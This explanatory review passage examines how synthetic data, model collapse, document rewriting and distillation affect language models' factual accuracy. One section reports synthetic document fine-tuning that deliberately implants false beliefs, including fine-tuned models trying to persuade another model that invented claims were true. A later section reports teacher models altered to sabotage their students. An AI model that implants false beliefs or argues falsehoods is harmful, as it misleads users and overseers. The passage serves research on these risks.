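A model can have low loss and perplexity and still make false statements. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (*Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, 2025) therefore tested their model on factual questions during repeated training. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, on 8,000 short Wikipedia passages. In each generation, continuations written by the previous model made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the training text.

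The test used 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The subjects were global facts, world religions, and high-school geography, US history and world history. Each prompt listed four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

Keisha and colleagues describe three stages. In the first, the model keeps its knowledge. In the second, accuracy falls while the answers remain well formed and confident. In the third, the output becomes incoherent and accuracy drops to 28% or less. The model trained on 100% synthetic text entered the second stage within a few generations and went on to the third. With 50% synthetic text, the second stage began about halfway through the experiment, and with 25% it began later.

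The second stage is the most dangerous for users because they can't tell from an answer's style or confidence that it is wrong. One question was about Spanish motives in the Americas. With 25% synthetic text, the model gave the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, a probability of 0.999 before the loop and 0.945 at generation 4. At generation 6, it chose a wrong answer, "escaping oppression at home", with almost the same confidence, a probability of 0.936.

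The usual measures of text quality could also fail to detect this. In the fully synthetic run, the perplexity of the model's own text stayed stable from generation 5 to 10, while the model's perplexity on real articles rose.

The decline also depended on the prompt format and the subject of the training text. With 50% synthetic text, accuracy in US history collapsed by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but only around generation 8 when it asked for a short answer. In another test, Keisha and colleagues trained models on passages about world religions and asked questions on the same subject. Accuracy fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points when the training passages were general.

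Keisha and colleagues tested one small model, and with 100 questions per subject, each subject's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. They report no run with 0% synthetic text, so repeated fine-tuning alone may have caused some of the decline. But the decline was faster when more of the training text was synthetic, which suggests that the generated text contributed.

The paper also contains contradictions. The main text defines the mixing ratio as the synthetic share, while one part of the appendix defines it as the real share. Only the first definition fits the results, since the run labelled 100% collapsed fastest. The appendix also gives average accuracies of 41% to 72% for the three ways of asking, but no accuracy in the corresponding graph exceeds about 35%. The order of the stages is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

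### Lost facts and stale facts

So far the facts themselves have stayed the same. In reality people move and governments change, so a perfect copy of a true statement can become false. Le's theory covers both problems by following a chain of models that train partly on fresh data and partly on text from the previous model. The share of facts that the chain gets right eventually settles at

q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

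Here φ is the probability that the fresh data supply a given fact, σ is the probability that the synthetic text passes on a fact that the previous model got right, and u is the probability that the fact changes between generations. A model can get a fact right from the fresh data or, failing that, from the synthetic text, if the text passes the fact on and the fact hasn't changed.

Take φ = 0.3 and σ = 0.8. If nothing changes, u = 0 and

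q* = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68

Starting from a model that knows everything, accuracy falls to 86% in the next generation, then to 78% and 74%, and levels off at 68%. If 10% of facts change in each generation, u = 0.1 and

q* = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.3 / 0.496 ≈ 0.60

Le also gives a formula for the share of stale answers, meaning answers that used to be true but no longer are. With these numbers, that share is about 8%. The chain has lost 32% of facts altogether in both cases, so all the additional errors in the changing world are stale answers. If φ is zero and copying is imperfect, accuracy eventually falls to zero even in a world that never changes.

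The share φ differs from the percentage of fresh text because common facts turn up even in a small fresh sample, while rare ones usually do not. In the Darwin experiment, the 30% of text that was fresh alone contained 40% of the rarer words.

### The experiment with 2,000 invented facts

To test the theory on facts, Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each to one of 50 cities, so OPT-125m could not have known these facts beforehand. The human-style text mentioned 200 of the people hundreds of times, the next 800 a few times and the last 1,000 about once. Each generation trained on fresh sentences with the current cities and on text from the previous model. Le then asked the model where each person lived and took the city it gave the highest probability as its answer.

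Le built the chains in two ways. In restart chains, every generation started from Meta's original OPT-125m weights (the trained values of its parameters), so knowledge of the invented people could pass from one model to the next only through text. In inherit chains, each generation continued from the previous model's weights. The table shows average accuracy over generations 6 to 10 when 30% of the data was fresh, with the share of stale answers in brackets. The last column is for a chain trained entirely on fresh data.

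| Facts changing per generation | Restart | Inherit | Fully fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 5% | 20% (2%) | 55% (5%) | 53% |
| 10% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 20% | 15% (5%) | 40% (14%) | 52% |
| 40% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

In the static world, the restart chain got 19% of the facts right, compared with 55% for the fully fresh chain. No facts had changed, so none of its errors were stale. When 40% of facts changed in each generation, stale answers rose to 8% for the restart chain and 21% for the inherit chain, but stayed at or below 3% with fully fresh data.

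A model that keeps its old weights can accumulate facts over generations, because each fresh sample mentions some obscure people that the last one missed. This is how the inherit chain beat even the fully fresh chain in the static world. But the weights also retain old addresses, and the model may see no new sentence that corrects them. Once 10% of facts changed per generation, the inherit chain fell behind the fully fresh one. It still got more answers right than the restart chain at every rate of change, but more of its errors were once true. Such errors may be harder for a user to catch, because old sources will confirm them.

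The formula predicted the restart chains well after Le had measured φ and σ in the static world. For people mentioned a few times, it predicted accuracy in the changing world with an average error of 2.3 percentage points. It failed for the 200 most famous people, because accuracy for them hardly declined in the static world and Le could not separate φ from σ. It also describes inherit chains poorly, because knowledge in the weights does not pass through the text.

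Inheriting can also do harm when the original weights contain useful knowledge. Le trained OPT-125m on abstracts of language-technology papers from 2023 to 2026, again with 30% fresh data. Inherit chains became worse at predicting rare words than restart chains. The restart chains recovered OPT's general knowledge of English in every generation, while the inherit chains gradually lost it. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no frontier developer, as of 2025, that had built a new model by continuing directly from its predecessor's weights, so restart chains are the closer comparison for pre-training from scratch. But restart chains still have an advantage over a model trained from scratch, because each generation starts from weights trained on human text.

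### How much of the web AI has written

Whether such loops could form by accident depends on how much AI text developers collect from the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the best measurement so far in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages, covering January 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. By the end of that period, AI had written or edited some of the text on about 24% of pages with enough text to analyse. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

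AI text is much more common in some parts of the web than in others. In August 2026, its share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages without any English. It was about 30% for .com sites but only 6% for .edu and .gov sites. The most heavily linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, had 12%, while the least linked, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages, had 28%. These least linked sites are also likely to have facts that appear nowhere else, so AI text is spreading fastest where a copying error would be hardest to correct from other pages.

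Detecting AI text on a single page is much harder than estimating its overall share. Visokay and colleagues mainly used an open Pangram detector trained on labelled examples. It caught 72% of AI-written texts on a standard English benchmark, but only 36% on a benchmark in other languages. They had set it to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, but on pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages and caught 71% of the AI texts in other languages.

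If a detector's error rates are known, its estimate of the share of AI text can be corrected. Suppose a detector flags 25% of a group of pages, catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text. The true AI share is then (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 30%. Visokay and colleagues made a more elaborate correction, using different error rates for different types of page and a second detector for English. A developer who deleted every page the open detector flagged would still keep more than a quarter of the English AI text and throw away many bilingual pages written by people.

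The 24% figure also doesn't measure how many pages lack fresh data, because the detectors treat a chatbot-polished page that adds new facts the same as a page that contains only a chatbot's guesses. For example, a shop owner who has a chatbot polish a page about new opening hours is still adding a fact from outside the chain of models.

### How closely pre-training resembles the loop

Developers filter web text before training on it. Most of the pre-training text for the open model Olmo 3 comes from Common Crawl, but simple filters remove 76% of the pool, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). They remove documents that have banned words in their web addresses, are very short or very long, contain too few letters and numbers, or repeat themselves heavily. None of these rules checks who wrote a page or whether it is true. They could remove the gibberish of a late-stage collapse, but not the fluent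 false answers that Keisha and colleagues found earlier in the loop. Filtering could leave the finished training set with a higher or lower share of AI text than the crawl.

Actual pre-training is much closer to accumulation than to replacement. About three quarters of the pages that Visokay and colleagues analysed still had no AI text in August 2026, whereas Le's mixed chains had only 10% to 50% fresh data. Common Crawl has archived the web since 2008, so developers can still use text from before chatbots. Developers also filter the accumulated data and have limited computing budgets, so the fixed-size samples that Kazdan and colleagues used may be the closest match to actual pre-training.

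Old archives protect against the loss of facts, but they do not help with facts that have since changed. A 2019 crawl, for example, gives the office-holders of 2019. Accumulation could even make outdated answers more common if old statements outnumber new ones, but Le did not test accumulation in the changing world. The supply of new human text is not guaranteed either. Le also analyses the possibility that people may stop finding things out for themselves when they can ask a model.

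The direct evidence on facts comes from models with at most about a billion parameters, trained repeatedly on model output under harsher conditions than real pre-training. It supports concern about rare and changing facts more than the prediction that future models will become useless. Frontier developers do train models on the output of earlier ones. OpenAI, for example, used text from three GPT-5 models to train GPT-6 Astra. But developers who add synthetic text on purpose often give the generating model source text. Most of the synthetic text for Arcee's Trinity models, for example, was rephrased web text, so its facts could come from the original pages rather than an earlier model's memory.

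## Rewriting human documents

A model that rewrites a document does not need to recall the facts in it, because the text is in its prompt. The developer gives a generator a seed document and asks it to paraphrase the text, turn it into questions and answers, or write study notes on it. A second model then trains on the output, often together with the original. A faithful rewrite adds no new facts, but it may help the second model learn more of the facts in the document. Training on the original document several times takes less compute, and most of the experiments below compare the two methods.

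### Why one wording is not enough

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. In the basic version, each person had one six-sentence biography that gave these facts in the same order. They trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked it the same questions about the other half.

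The model could recite the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the date always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, still could not answer the questions reliably. Varying the text worked much better:

| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
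|---|---|
| One, in the usual order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, all in the usual order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal state at a given point in the text. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe placed just after the name predicted the employer no better than chance. Accuracy stayed at about 2% until the word before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the text before it, roughly as "the person born on this date, in this city, who studied this subject there, works at Meta". A question that contains only the name does not supply that cue.

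When the order and wording vary across biographies of the same person, the name is the only dependable cue, so the model attaches the facts to it. Repeating a single biography only strengthens the model's reliance on that biography's order and wording. With five shuffled biographies per person, the probe could read all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

A small model can do the rewriting because the facts are already in the documents and only need to be reordered and reworded. Rewriting only some of the documents may be enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy also rose for the others. Questions also helped if they were introduced early enough in training. A model pre-trained on a mix of one biography per person and questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

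Famous people already have many differently worded biographies on the web. The problem mainly affects obscure facts, including singleton facts, which may appear there in only one wording.

### Tests of recall on real documents

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of rewriting real articles. They used 3,449 short questions about obscure facts from the SimpleQA test, choosing those with a Wikipedia article among their sources. They then trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on either the original articles or about 4 billion words of rewritten text. In their own method, Active Reading, the generator first lists ways to study that particular document, such as arranging its events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a known one, and then carries out each of them.

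| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |
| None, but with the article shown beside the question | 65.9% |

After Active Reading, the model did as well from memory as the untrained model did with access to the article. That baseline is weak, since a larger instruction-tuned Llama model scored 90.6% with the article. The generator's prompt in this run also mentioned the upcoming trivia test, but the model still scored 63.3% without that hint.

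The methods produced synthetic text that contained a similar number of the answers. Synthetic questions covered the most answers but produced a weaker model than Active Reading. Lin and colleagues think Active Reading did better because its text was more varied. Paraphrases and synthetic questions soon became repetitive, and adding more of them stopped helping, while adding Active Reading text was still improving results at 4 billion words.

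*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, which creates variety more mechanically. A generator lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then explains how pairs and triples of them are related in that document. GPT-4 used this method to produce 455 million tokens from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, reports that training on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on 4,609 multiple-choice questions from 39.5% to 56.2%, without access to the source texts. Training on the source texts themselves lowered accuracy slightly, and simple rephrasing helped much less than EntiGraph. Letting the original model look up passages raised its accuracy to 60.4%, so EntiGraph provided about 80% of the gain from lookup.

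EntiGraph also improved precision in longer answers. Yang asked models to summarise the books from memory and had GPT-4 check each claim. When asked for a longer summary, the model trained on the raw books added many false claims and few important true ones. The EntiGraph model added more of the important true claims, with only a small increase in false ones.

### How much a rewrite can add

Yang explains the gain with a simplified model of a document. Suppose it mentions V entities and states a relation from one entity to another with probability λ/V, so that each entity has about λ stated relations. Someone who memorises the document knows only these. But if it relates A to B and B to C, a rewrite can spell out how A relates to C. For a large V, the share of pairs that the student eventually knows approaches

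(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

Here ρ is the probability that the chain of relations starting from an entity soon runs out. If λ = 2, ρ is about 0.20 and the limit is about 63%. The other 37% of pairs have no chain between them, so rewriting cannot connect them, however much text the generator produces. The calculation assumes that every chain yields a true relation, but a real generator may invent a link that the document does not support.

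A strong generator might also add facts from its own memory, and the student would then be learning from GPT-4 rather than the books. To test this, Yang replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model close in ability to the student. The student's accuracy was lower at every amount of text but rose at the same rate, and it still ended up above the 51.3% that GPT-4 scored from memory. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a larger generator did not help the 8B student, which scored 66.3% after training on text from an 8B generator and 62.3% with text from a 70B one. It did help a 70B student, which scored 77.1% with the 70B generator's text and 71.5% with the 8B generator's. Most of the gain for the 8B students in both studies therefore seems to come from the seed documents.

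The benefit is smaller in the one comparison from a much larger model. In *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a model with a trillion parameters, the Kimi Team tested an early version of the model on SimpleQA after three kinds of further training. Ten passes over the original Wikipedia text gave 23.76% correct answers. Ten passes over a single rephrased version gave 27.39%, and one pass over each of ten rephrased versions gave 28.94%. Rephrasing once added 3.6 percentage points, and using ten versions instead of one added another 1.6, a gain small enough to be partly chance. The team rephrased each of its other large knowledge collections at most twice.

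Recall also becomes harder as the number of documents grows. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the training set, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, and by mixing in much more ordinary pre-training text.

With these changes they rewrote all of Wikipedia, 6 million articles, into a trillion tokens. The resulting WikiExpert model answered 23.5% of the full SimpleQA correctly, compared with 7.3% for the Llama model it started from and 17.1% for a Llama model 50 times its size. It improved much less on two tests of better-known facts, from 29.0% to 31.2% and from 64.3% to 68.5%. WikiExpert had trained on 8 trillion more tokens than the original Llama model, counting repetitions and ordinary text, so the comparison does not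 show how much a model would have gained from equally long training on the original articles.

These scores measure accuracy, so they do not show whether a model that missed a question gave a false answer or declined to answer. Lin and colleagues give one example of a false answer. They asked a partly successful model who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and it named Geoffrey Hinton, who won in a different year according to the same article. The model had learned the names of the award's winners but not the year each of them won.

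### Rewriting a whole pre-training corpus

In the recall experiments, researchers rewrote selected documents and tested models' recall of the facts in them. Kang and colleagues instead rewrote a broad sample of unfiltered web pages, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, and measured the models' loss on other human text.

Rephrased text did no harm in a single round of training, even when it replaced the web pages entirely, but it was not clearly better than them when used alone. It helped mainly when mixed with natural web text. Kang and colleagues extrapolated their curves to much larger models and predicted that a model trained only on rephrased text would perform worse than one trained on web text. They did not test further rounds, in which each new model would rewrite the corpus for the next.

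Textbook chapters that the generator wrote from a bare outline did worse. Models trained only on these chapters had a notably higher loss than models trained on web pages, and a mixture containing two thirds textbook chapters also did worse than web pages alone. A mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook web pages after about 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues compare these results to the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. A rewriter can take facts and some variety from millions of human authors, whereas the textbook generator had to supply nearly everything itself.

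Loss is a poor measure of factual accuracy, however. Suppose a rewrite changes the year of a battle, and a student model trained on it then gives the correct year a probability of 1% instead of 90%. In a 1,000-token article that mentions the year once, this raises the average loss by ln(90)/1,000, or about 0.0045. A slight improvement in predicting the other 999 tokens would offset this increase. The experiments by Kang and colleagues show that rephrasing preserves the general usefulness of web text, but they cannot show that it preserves the facts.

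### SYNTH, a corpus made entirely from seeds

The most ambitious test of rewriting drops the original text. *It's All Training* describes how the developers of SYNTH chose 58,698 articles, most from a list of important topics that Wikipedia's editors maintain. They cut these into passages totaling about 80 million tokens and amplified each passage 100 times. One model wrote questions about a passage, and another wrote the reasoning and answers using that passage and a similar one. Both models had been fine-tuned on examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

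In 20% of the rows, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because the question is absurd or ambiguous or has no good answer. Without such rows, every question in the corpus would have a confident answer, and the model would learn to always give one.

To measure precision, the developers asked models "What do you know about…?" for 500 subjects from the seed articles. Another model split the answers into single claims and marked each as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or inconclusive. Precision was the percentage of claims that were supported, excluding inconclusive ones. The SYNTH model with 600 million parameters reached 79.3%, compared with 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, a web-trained model of similar size from Alibaba. The SYNTH model had trained on 158 billion tokens, and Qwen3-0.6B on about 36 trillion. But 47% of the SYNTH model's claims were inconclusive.

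The 500 subjects came from SYNTH's own seeds, which gives its models a large advantage. They were trained intensively on the seed articles, while the other models were trained on them along with everything else on the web. A fairer control would be a model of the same design trained on ordinary Wikipedia text. The developers trained one, and it scored much lower than the SYNTH model on general benchmarks, but they left it out of the precision comparison.

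A second test used 600 Wikipedia articles that were not among the seeds. It compared the paper's largest model with OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about the same number of parameters per token. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Subjects | Abstention | Precision when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH mixture-of-experts | In SYNTH's seeds | 20% | 82% |
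| SYNTH mixture-of-experts | Not in the seeds | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE | In SYNTH's seeds | 1% | 83% |
| OLMoE | Not in the seeds | 7% | 81% |

The SYNTH model identified many of the subjects it had not been trained on and declined to describe them. If it had identified all of them, its precision on the remaining third should have stayed near 82%. Instead, more than a third of the claims that the judge could check were false. OLMoE had learned about many more of these subjects, so it could answer more often without losing precision. It made 10,581 supported claims and 2,459 contradicted ones, while the SYNTH model made 960 supported claims and 596 contradicted ones. The SYNTH model therefore made about a quarter as many false claims as OLMoE, but only an eleventh as many true ones.

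The high rate of abstention may come partly from the 20% of rows that call for a refusal, correction or hedge, as the developers say. They did not train a version without those rows, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rows from the effect of using a small, closed set of seeds. OLMoE's training differed in many other ways.

There is also some evidence that the models learned to express uncertainty. The reasoning in SYNTH contains symbols that mark claims as certain or uncertain. When uncertainty symbols outnumbered certainty symbols in the largest model's reasoning, the average share of supported claims in its answers fell from 50% to 41%. The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, also used the symbols, but they did not indicate whether its claims were true.

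A model trained on SYNTH learns little beyond what is in the dataset's seed documents. The 600-million-parameter model answered only 1.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Careful rewriting can make a small model fairly precise about a chosen body of knowledge, but someone still has to select documents that contain the facts users will ask about.

### When the rewriter adds false claims

All these methods depend on the rewriter staying close to its source, which it sometimes fails to do. Yang and his co-authors checked 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph corpus by hand. They judged 53% to be subjective, such as interpretations of a character's motives. The source supported 94.4% of the rest (margin of error 88.9% to 98.6%), which leaves about four unsupported sentences out of 70. At that rate, if sentences average 25 tokens, the full corpus would contain nearly half a million unsupported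 sentences.

The books were also easy to understand, and Yang expects more invented content with harder material such as research papers. *It's All Training* criticises EntiGraph and Active Reading because neither has a step that verifies facts, so the generator's mistakes pass to the student. The Kimi Team compared each rewritten passage with its source, but still lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the unsolved problems of using synthetic data at scale.

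A false claim probably does more damage if the generator repeats it consistently. Suppose a generator rewrites a biography 100 times and has a 5% chance of garbling the birth date each time. The correct date will appear about 95 times and various wrong ones about five times in total. Earlier research cited in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) suggests that when claims conflict, which one a model learns depends partly on how often each appears, so the model should usually learn the correct date. If there is only one rewrite and it gets the date wrong, no correct version offsets the error unless the original stays in the training set. And if the generator has learned a wrong date and substitutes it every time, all 100 versions will contain the same error.

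Slocum and colleagues tested what happens when the synthetic documents do agree on a falsehood. They adapted a method from Wang and colleagues (2025) called synthetic document fine-tuning, which gives a model false beliefs on purpose. They began with a detailed description of a world where a false statement is true, such as one where bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. A generator then wrote news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents set in that world, and revised them. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 false statements, ranging from plausible news to violations of basic physics.

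The models also applied the false statements in other tasks. When asked to write software for a smart oven, the cake model used the wrong temperature. It also factored the higher temperature into its estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Most of the false beliefs survived when Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also survived four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. Some of the fine-tuned models tried to persuade the other model that the false claims were true, citing details from the invented documents.

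Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Plausible mistakes are therefore the most dangerous, because the model has little other knowledge that contradicts them and a human reviewer is more likely to miss them.

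Varied documents implanted beliefs more deeply than paraphrases of a single description. The variety that helps a model retrieve true facts evidently works just as well for false ones. The usual signs of dishonesty would not reveal a deeply implanted false belief, because the model would be stating what its training gave it reason to believe.

These experiments are a worst case for ordinary rewriting. Slocum and colleagues deliberately made the documents agree, and tens of thousands of documents supporting each falsehood made up half of the fine-tuning documents. A careless paraphraser would seldom repeat an error so consistently, but a rewriter instructed to correct its sources might, because it would make the same mistaken correction in every document on the subject.

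### The proposal to correct the human corpus

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, proposed such a rewriter in June 2025. He wrote on X that the next Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". He said xAI would then train on the result, because existing models had learned from too much uncorrected "garbage".

The proposal addresses a real problem, because human text contains many errors and models learn them. A model can also fix some of them reliably, such as a sum that does not add up or a date that contradicts the rest of the article. The other methods in this section take their facts from the seed document, but Musk's rewriter would overrule the document when the two disagree. Unless it consults another source, its corrections and additions come from what it learned in training, largely from the same uncorrected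 text. If it is wrong about an obscure fact, it could replace the only correct statement of that fact in the corpus. Retraining on the new corpus would then remove the disagreement that might have exposed the mistake. On disputed political or historical questions, the developer's choice of what counts as an error would also shape every document on the subject.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Its announcement credited a large expansion of reinforcement learning and did not describe training on a rewritten corpus. In October, the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by Grok, with more than 800,000 articles. Many of them carried a notice saying that the text was adapted from Wikipedia. Grokipedia is a public version of part of Musk's idea, but its launch did not test whether a model trained on such corrections makes fewer false statements than one trained on the originals.

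## Learning from a stronger model

A faithful rewrite takes its facts from a seed document, whereas in distillation they come from the teacher model. Distillation has two main forms. In one, the teacher writes text, such as answers to a list of questions, and the student trains on it like any other text. This requires only the teacher's output, so a developer can do it with another company's model. In the other, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself. At every token, the developer compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's towards the teacher's. This corrects the student in situations that its own mistakes have created, which the teacher's text seldom contains.

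### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The usual measure of the gap between the two models' probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. If T(x) and S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer x,

forward KL = Σ T(x) ln(T(x)/S(x))

reverse KL = Σ S(x) ln(S(x)/T(x))

Forward and reverse KL are both zero only when the teacher and student assign the same probability to every answer. Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability for that answer, and reverse KL weights it by the student's.

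Suppose a question about someone's birthplace has three possible answers, and neither of two students matches the teacher:

| | Lyon | Lille | Nice | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50% | 49% | 1% | | |
| Broad student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student. The narrow student gives Lille only 1%, compared with the teacher's 49%, and this adds 0.49 × ln(49), or about 1.9, to its forward KL. In reverse KL the same omission has a weight of only 1%, so it has little effect. Reverse KL penalises the broad student most for giving 33% to Nice, which is very unlikely under the teacher. Training with forward KL therefore pushes a student to cover all the teacher's likely answers, even if it also gives some probability to bad ones. Training with reverse KL allows the student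 to concentrate on one of the teacher's likely answers and give the rest almost no probability.

Either compromise can hurt reliability. The broad student outputs "Nice" a third of the time, and the narrow one assigns 98% probability to an answer that the teacher gives about 50%.

Training on the teacher's text amounts to minimizing forward KL, because each answer appears in the text about as often as the teacher gives it. On-policy distillation can use either direction but usually uses reverse KL, partly because reverse KL tends to produce better answers on a single try. However, *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) found that the answers were also less varied.

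A student able to match its teacher perfectly would end up the same whether it was trained with forward or reverse KL, but perhaps not at the same speed. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a choice that the teacher makes 20% of the time and the student only 0.07% of the time. By the paper's formula, forward KL initially pushes the student towards that choice about 50 times as hard as reverse KL does. The same applies to a fact that the student has never learned, because the student gives the right answer almost no probability.

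### Skills transfer more easily than facts

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested this with facts that no model could know or work out. They made 25 lookup tables, each assigning a random digit to every pair of digits. A question applies one table to two four-digit numbers, digit by digit, so a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. To test a skill, they had models evaluate expressions with branches, which require keeping one result while working out another.

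The students were four models with 0.6 billion to 7 billion parameters. They had already learned 20 of the tables and could apply them in a simple chain, where each step uses the previous step's result. One teacher had also learned the other five tables, and another could also handle branches. Tang and Yang then used reverse KL on the students' own text.

The skill transferred well. On branching structures that neither teacher training nor distillation had included, the students averaged 79.10%, compared with 0.72% when the teacher had nothing new to transfer. Few of the facts transferred. The students got 13.12% of single lookups right in the five new tables and 0.54% of chains of these lookups. The chain score adds little evidence, because one wrong lookup out of seven makes the result wrong. However, the failures looked like confabulations. In one example, the student set out every step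 in the correct format but filled in wrong numbers, such as 0135 instead of 8135.

For two of the students, Tang and Yang also changed the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the text. The table shows accuracy on single lookups in the new tables.

| Student | Reverse KL, student's text | Forward KL, student's text | Forward KL, teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.95% | 54.10% | 54.05% |
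| Gemma-2-2B | 32.95% | 94.10% | 93.00% |

Forward KL recovered much of the missing knowledge, and who had written the text made almost no difference. Training on the student's own text mainly helped with the branching skill. A developer may not have to choose between forward and reverse KL, because a method called ToDi, which mixes them token by token, did better than either one in Qwen3-4B. It reached 64.3% on new lookups and, with the other teacher, 86.4% on new branching structures.

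The same pattern appeared with real questions. Tang and Yang collected 809 questions about facts from 2026, too recent for Qwen3-4B to have learned, and fine-tuned a teacher on the answers until it got 84.55% right. After reverse-KL distillation on the same questions, the student's accuracy was 9.64%, slightly below its initial 11.25%. Distillation from a teacher trained in competition mathematics raised accuracy on new problems from 17.41% to 23.88%. That gain was only 13 problems out of 201, so the failure to pass on facts is better established here than the success with mathematics. The main comparison on real questions did not include forward KL.

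On-policy distillation with reverse KL should help most with facts that follow from rules, because a student model that reasons better can work them out. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, it leaves the student with roughly the knowledge it already had, so a small model may reason almost as well as its teacher but still know far less.

### When the teacher is wrong

Reverse KL is slow to pass on behaviors the student rarely shows, including the teacher's errors. Li and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to end a list one item too early in about 20% of their outputs, a mistake their students almost never made at first. After 42 training steps on the students' own text, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by an average of 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model, while reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points.

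This protection is limited. When Li and colleagues extended the training to 210 steps, three of eight runs with one student picked up the error under reverse KL. Students that already made the error in as few as 0.1% to 0.3% of their outputs picked it up within the original 42 steps. If false beliefs behave the same way, reverse KL would mostly block errors peculiar to the teacher and reinforce misconceptions the student already leans towards. However, Li and colleagues tested slips in lists and database queries, not false statements about the world.

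One of their tests comes closer to confabulation. They trained a teacher to replace a real item number with a particular ten-token wrong one. Under forward KL, the student learned to depart from the real numbers but not to reproduce the teacher's wrong one.

Such errors are also easy to miss. Developers often test a model by always taking its most probable token. In one model family, students tested this way looked almost perfect, but under ordinary sampling they made the error as often as the teacher did.

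Teachers can also mislead a student when they assess its answers. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, had students write several answers to each question and checked whether the teacher's probabilities favoured right answers over wrong ones. With Gemma-3-12B as the teacher, they favoured the wrong answer in 23% to 27% of comparisons in mathematics. With Qwen3-32B on superGPQA, a broad knowledge exam, they did so in 66%. Two smaller Qwen3 teachers made this error slightly less often on the same exam, in 60% and 62% of comparisons, so a larger teacher does not always assess answers better.

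Zhan and colleagues also suspect that overconfidence passes from teacher to student. They altered teachers so that the teachers still scored well but any student that learned from them performed badly. One student's accuracy on a test of common-sense questions fell from 69% to 28%, and many of its wrong answers were fluent and confident. They suggest that reward training had taught the teachers to guess and that the students had copied the habit. They base this on reading the outputs of students trained by these altered teachers, so it is still a hypothesis about ordinary distillation.

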